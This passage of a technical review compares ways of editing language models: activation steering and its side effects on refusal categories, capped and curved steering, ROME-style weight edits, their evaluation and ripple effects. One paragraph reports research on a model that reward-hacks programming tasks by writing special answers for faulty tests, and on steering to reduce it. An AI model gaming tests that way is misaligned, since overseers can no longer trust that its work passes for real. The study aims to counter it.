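
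| Model | Requests of the same kind | Requests of the other four kinds | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The edits affected other kinds of request 91–96% as much as the intended kind. This is partly because the removed directions included the ones for refusing in general, which all five categories share, so an edit for copyright was bound to affect deception as well. But even after Sharma and colleagues took out the general part, the categories' remaining directions overlapped by 0.27 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0005 for random directions. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, an edit for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and harmful ones, but edits for those requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

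In a tensor product representation (TPR), editing one role leaves the others unchanged if the role vectors are linearly independent. Behaviours such as "refuses because of copyright" and "refuses because of deception" have no such guarantee, and may share most of their content. Symbolic edits might have fewer side effects because their targets are easier to separate. This is a guess, because researchers have tested those edits only on the task they were fitted to.

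### How strong should an edit be?

In constituent surgery, the formula determines the size of the change. Steering doesn't determine the size, so researchers have to search for one. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

One way to avoid overshooting is to make the change depend on the hidden state. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this for a 27-billion-parameter model that sometimes cheats on programming tasks, for example by writing special answers for faulty tests. They first found a direction v, of length 1, that separates reasoning about cheating from reasoning that rejects it. They then compared adding a fixed amount along v with capping:

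h′ = h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

Capping v·h at a threshold τ of 3 lowers a token with v·h = 5 to 3 and leaves one with v·h = 1 unchanged. Subtracting 2v from both would also bring the first to 3, but would push the second to −1 even though it was already below the threshold. Like surgery, capping takes account of what is already in the hidden state. Meek and colleagues report that their interventions reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and that vectors from programming tasks also reduced cheating in other kinds of task.

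The best layer for steering varies as well. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) used a 32-dimensional linear model to approximate how a change to the last token's hidden state passes through GPT-2-large. For properties such as sentiment, toxicity and irony, the linear model ranked the layers by their influence on the result almost perfectly (rank correlations of at least 0.99). Its estimates of each layer's influence also show how to divide a change between layers. Suppose a unit of steering shifts the result by 1 at one layer and by 3 at another. To shift the result by 10 with the smallest sum of squared amounts, one would add 1 unit at the first layer and 3 at the second. That sum is 10, compared with 12.5 for equal amounts and 100 for using the first layer alone.

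In GPT-2-large, spreading the change equally over all layers often took two to five times as much of this "energy" as the calculated schedule. The linear model was less accurate for the two smaller versions of GPT-2, with average rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.81. Nettasinghe and Joseph see a trend with model size, but three sizes of one old model family are weak evidence about larger models.

### Steering along curved paths

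Increasing the steering strength α moves the hidden state in a straight line. This is a problem for concepts that lie on a curve, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of the circle apart. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the points that represent days.

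Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B around the curve instead. They asked it questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the hidden states for each answer, and drew a smooth curve s through the averages. The two kinds of path from a start to an end are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

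curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where t goes from 0 to 1, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two ends along the curve. On the curved path the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight one it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account by the interpretability company behind the work, shows it producing words that aren't days at all.

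To measure this, the researchers added up the distance between the model's output probabilities and those it produces without intervention, along the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. For people's ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Over four tasks, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average.

They also searched in the other direction, for hidden states that would make the output probabilities follow their natural curve. The resulting paths matched the curve through the hidden states better than straight paths did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, against 0.42 for straight paths. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's behaviour and isn't just an artefact of the plot.

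The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so they differ only for partial changes. A symbolic edit that replaces Monday with Thursday goes from one endpoint to the other without using the points in between. In a TPR, the filler vectors for the seven days can also lie on a circle, but the formula doesn't define a curve between fillers. It therefore can't be used to find a sensible state halfway between Monday and Thursday, or between a neutral and an enthusiastic tone.

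Curved steering can be selective too. In another experiment, the model processed a long random walk over a 5-by-5 grid of arbitrary words, and its hidden states came to form a curved sheet with two coordinates. Changing one coordinate moved the predicted position mostly up or down the grid, and changing the other moved it mostly sideways. This resembles an edit that changes the filler for "row" but not the one for "column".

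### The methods side by side

| | Activation patching | Activation steering | Symbolic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Two prompts for each edit | 144 examples per concept in AxBench; 1,014 pairs of prompts per rule in RealControlBench | Thousands of inputs from a template, which then serve for every edit |
| Knowledge needed in advance | A source prompt that differs in the right way | Which texts have the property | A list of all fillers and roles, and the filler to be replaced |
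| What changes | Everything that differs between the two states | Usually a broad tendency, at every token | One item or one position |
| Strength | Nothing to set | Found by trial and error | Fixed by the formula |
| Side effects | Other contents of the source state come along | Poorer answers at high strength; changes in related behaviours | Unknown outside the task |
| Cost | One extra run per edit | Two averages and a search for the strength | Fitting a formula for each layer, then a quick calculation per edit |
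| Models and text | 8 to 20 billion parameters in Zhang and McCoy's test, on template sentences | 2 to 27 billion parameters, on open-ended text | 20 billion parameters, on template problems |

Symbolic analysis takes far more resources than steering. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example, so the steering data for one concept cost less than a cent. Better steering methods need somewhat different data but not much more of it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), for example, trains on 72 pairs of preferred and rejected answers per concept. The symbolic analysis of six tasks in GPT-OSS took over 3,000 processor hours.

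Symbolic edits in GPT-OSS succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 28–39% for steering, but these rates don't show that symbolic edits are more reliable, because the two methods were tested on different kinds of task. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula to each task and edited problems of the same form as those used for fitting. The steering vectors had to impose a rule on open-ended answers to unfamiliar questions, which nobody has shown a symbolic formula can do.

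Prompting is also a better alternative to symbolic edits than to steering. An edit that replaces "spy" with "astronaut" is meant to make GPT-OSS answer as if someone had typed "astronaut", and typing it is easier. For now, such edits are more useful for testing a theory about hidden states than for controlling a model.

Neither of the two 2026 papers on symbolic formulas compares their edits with steering on the same task. Zhang and McCoy note only that steering also assumes that adding and subtracting vectors changes behaviour in meaningful ways. A fair comparison could start with sentences that differ only in their subject, and calculate one vector by averaging differences and another from the formula. According to the algebra, the two vectors should work equally well for nouns that appear as subjects in the examples. They should differ for a noun that appears only as an object, because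 the formula still yields a vector but there are no differences to average.

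## How do symbolic edits compare with model editing?

A symbolic edit lasts for one run, so replacing "spy" with "astronaut" in GPT-OSS has no effect on the next prompt that mentions a spy. Model editing changes the network's weights, so the change applies to every later input. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes controlling activations while a model runs from permanently updating a chosen subset of its weights.

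The usual target is a fact. An editor might, for example, make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

### A feed-forward layer as a key-value store

The best-known model editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

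Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token's vector separately. The network's first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the token's vector into a new vector k, and its second matrix W multiplies k to produce the output Wk. ROME treats k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it.

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt about a subject, added random noise to the subject's initial vectors, and then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, so ROME edits one of those:

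1. Find the subject's key k\* by averaging k at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new object when the layer outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that k\* returns v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

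The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions other keys use. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by a share of the same difference, v\* − Wk\*:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)·k / (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*

Suppose k\* = (1, 1) and C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], so other keys mostly use the first entry. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1). A subject with the key (1, 0) receives 20% of the change, and one with the key (0, 1) receives 80%. Without C, both would receive 50%. The formula therefore shifts side effects toward directions that few other keys use.

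The added matrix is a tensor product, like a single term of a tensor product representation (TPR). The value corresponds to the filler and the key to the role, and multiplying the matrix by a key unbinds the value. Subjects with similar keys interfere for the same reason that overlapping roles do.

However, the key doesn't contain the relation. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model computes the key at "Needle", before it processes the rest. It computes much the same key in "The Space Needle was designed by", so the layer returns the new value there too. Only the search in step 2 can keep that value from affecting other questions. ROME also works in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes a second edit.

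### The standard scores and two successors

Researchers usually score an edit on three counts. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, generalisation is whether it does so for paraphrases, and locality is whether other facts stay the same. Meng and colleagues measured locality with similar subjects, which an edit is most likely to disturb. They also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert. These are their percentages for GPT-2 XL, an early model:

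| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND (a trained network that calculates the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The efficacy and generalisation scores require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, so a third answer could still be more probable than both.

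MEMIT extended the approach to thousands of facts at once, with changes to several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that all three methods minimise versions of one quantity:

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K_new − V_new‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K_old − V_old‖²

Here Δ is the weight change, and each K holds the keys, and each V the values, of either the new or the old facts. ROME corresponds to an infinite λ₁, which forces an exact fit to the new facts. AlphaEdit corresponds to an infinite λ₂, which protects the old facts, and MEMIT falls between the two methods.

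### Success in realistic use

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama-2-7b-chat. Such methods score about 96% under the usual evaluation, but the average was 38.5% when the model had to write its own answers.

Two methods that store new facts in extra modules lower that average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and a form of fine-tuning scored 61.1%, but ROME had scored 95.5% on the same questions under the usual evaluation.

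Much of the gap arises because the usual evaluation gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens when testing the later ones, and cuts the output off at the correct length. In one test of ROME on Llama-3-8b, accuracy fell from 95% to 48% when the output ran until the model ended it. Some edited models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and others followed a correct answer with a false statement.

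The ranking of editing methods can also change with the metric and the number of facts edited at once, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. They also found that checking whether the output contains the right string tends to count some wrong answers as correct.

### Damage from many edits

Facts change continually, so a useful editing method has to work repeatedly on the same model. After 1,000 consecutive edits, Yang and colleagues measured a real-use accuracy of 0.1% for ROME in all three of their models and at most 0.2% for MEMIT. Fine-tuning scored between 23% and 53%. ROME also destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge they tested.

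Liu and colleagues attribute this to growth in the weights. MEMIT, applied one fact at a time, preserves the original facts but not earlier edits, and the upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit also preserves earlier edits, so the limit rises only logarithmically. In Llama-3-8B, both methods still failed by about 2,000 edits, whereas editing 10,000 facts in a single batch worked. They therefore derived an update that adds one fact at a time but reaches the same solution as a batch edit, for which the limit stays constant.

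This is an improvement, but one score remains poor. The table shows percentages for the MEMIT version of the method, applied to Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Edits | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

A stable MMLU score is evidently compatible with many changes to answers that should have stayed the same. (Success here means that the new answer is the model's first choice, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2022.)

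*ALOE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for older methods. In streams of up to 1,301 edits, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact in two Llama models. This did not happen in Qwen3-8B, but ROME's locality there was 0.20 or less. The paper's own method kept both efficacy and locality above 0.95 in every test, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

### Do changed facts reach their consequences?

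If a model learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister of the UK, it should also change its answer to "What year was the prime minister of the UK born?" Researchers call such consequences ripple effects.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, separated questions whose answer appears in the inserted sentence from questions whose answer doesn't. Their tests used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the table shows its accuracy in percent:

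| Method | Answer in the inserted fact | Answer not in it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Training all weights on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Putting the fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Most of the methods taught the model little beyond repeating the fact. PropMEND trains a network to produce weight changes that also let the model answer follow-up questions, but it did no better on those questions than stating the fact in the prompt. The scores are low partly because the model is small. A model taught that Starmer is prime minister can't give the prime minister's birth year if it never learned when Starmer was born.

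Other researchers also edit the facts that follow from the edited one. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits related facts together. It improved on the best earlier method by 9.4% on questions that take two to four steps to answer.

The results are considerably different with newer models. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited chat models multi-step questions as a user would. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with the new fact. They also measured how often the edit made the inserted answer more probable than the correct one on a different question about the same subject.

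| Model | Multi-step score, no edit | Multi-step score, ROME | Spillover, no edit (%) | Spillover, ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 2.2 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 2.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 6.3 | 67.3 |

ROME hasn't changed since 2022, but the models now tend to write out the first step and reason from it, as Qwen3.5-9B did in 81% of its correct answers. Once the model has written the inserted fact, it can work out the consequences through ordinary reasoning. The model often succeeds completely or not at all, with full marks on 57% of questions and none on 24%.

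This spillover is to be expected if the key identifies the subject but not the relation. For example, changing the Space Needle's location to Paris can make "Paris" a likely answer when the model is asked who designed it. Spillover was even higher with MEMIT, at 70–75%.

### Does knowing where a fact is stored help to change it?

ROME's design suggests finding where a fact is stored and editing it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already predicted correctly. For each fact, they compared the strength of the causal trace at a layer with ROME's success when editing that layer.

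At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding trace strength as a predictor raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the researchers also tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but the trace never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points.

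They suggest that a change at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Causal tracing was still useful for ROME, since edits work best on average at the subject's last token, but it doesn't predict the best layer for editing a particular fact.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed these doubts about causal tracing but found another way of locating facts that did help. For facts about athletes, they trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These layers look up the fact, while others turn it into an answer. Fine-tuning only the lookup layers produced edits that held up better in multiple-choice questions and when the researchers tried to retrain the old facts into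 the model. Hase and colleagues had mainly tested whether the model gave the new answer, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer could come back.

More recent evidence is mixed and comes mostly from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge. *QR-Erase* (2026) found that restricting the removal to selected layers consistently gave a better balance between forgetting and usefulness. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed, and found less collateral damage in models that keep different knowledge more separate. But *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that success doesn't depend causally on targeting the located weights. It notes that researchers normally have no independent record of where a model stores anything, and provides a testbed that fixes the location before training.

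Details unrelated to theory, such as the learning rate, can also matter more than the theory behind an editing method. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary MEMIT, run at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5, with a version that uses findings about how models recall facts to reduce spillover. Ordinary MEMIT at the lower rate did better on every measure. At the usual rate, the search for a new value produces vectors far longer than any the model normally computes.

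These results weaken any general claim that understanding a network leads to better edits, but they apply only indirectly to symbolic edits. Causal tracing identifies where to edit, and ROME then has to search for the vector to write there. A symbolic formula predicts that vector. In GPT-OSS, the mismatched edits, which used the vector predicted for the wrong structure, mostly failed. This is good evidence that the formula's content matters, but showing that the formula gives better edits than a method without one would take a direct comparison.

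### One run or every later input

| | Symbolic edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How the model represents one input | What the model recalls for every later input |
| Typical use | Replace or move a word in a sentence | Correct an outdated fact |
| Needed in advance | A fitted formula and a role for every item | A subject, a relation and a new object |
| Other prompts | No effect | Related answers may change, and damage can build up |
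| To undo it | Stop applying it | Restore the old weights |

Symbolic edits and weight edits suit almost entirely different tasks. A symbolic edit can swap the subject and object of one sentence to test how the model represents them. A weight edit that did this would also change how the model reads other sentences. The symbolic formulas for GPT-OSS, however, can't correct what the model remembers, because they describe only what the prompt contains. For example, they have no term for who is prime minister unless the prompt mentions it.

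Weight editing makes sense when a correction has to last without further intervention. When only a few facts need correcting, adding them to the prompt is a strong alternative, as the PropMEND results show, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Could a symbolic formula produce a lasting change?

In principle, a formula could replace the search in ROME's second step. A researcher would add the formula's edit vector to the value the layer already returns for a subject, then use ROME's equation to store the result. The calculated vector might be closer to the model's normal vectors than one found by search. But with the existing formulas, this would make the model treat "spy" as "astronaut" in every prompt. Changing a fact would require a formula for stored knowledge, with roles such as "city where it is located".

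The edits in the two 2026 papers on symbolic formulas change only hidden states. Kalajdzievski's if-then rules are closer in form to model editing, because one version adds the tensor product of a behaviour and a condition to the weights. But that method builds a new rule rather than deriving one from a symbolic description of what the model already does.

*Constructive Circuit Amplification*, by Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), may be the closest example of using a model's own mechanism to guide a weight change. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together perform a task. The method takes a correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem and finds the token where the incorrect one goes wrong. It then identifies the components that favour the right token there and trains only those.

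The circuit method raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 80.7% to 88.1% while changing 0.17% of the components, and scores on general tests hardly changed. Fine-tuning with LoRA reached 85.0%. Across four models, the circuit method did better than LoRA on two and worse on two.

Prakash and colleagues also trained on the same tokens without restricting the update to the circuit. The unrestricted training did better than the restricted version in five of eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finding the decisive token rather than from knowing which components to change.
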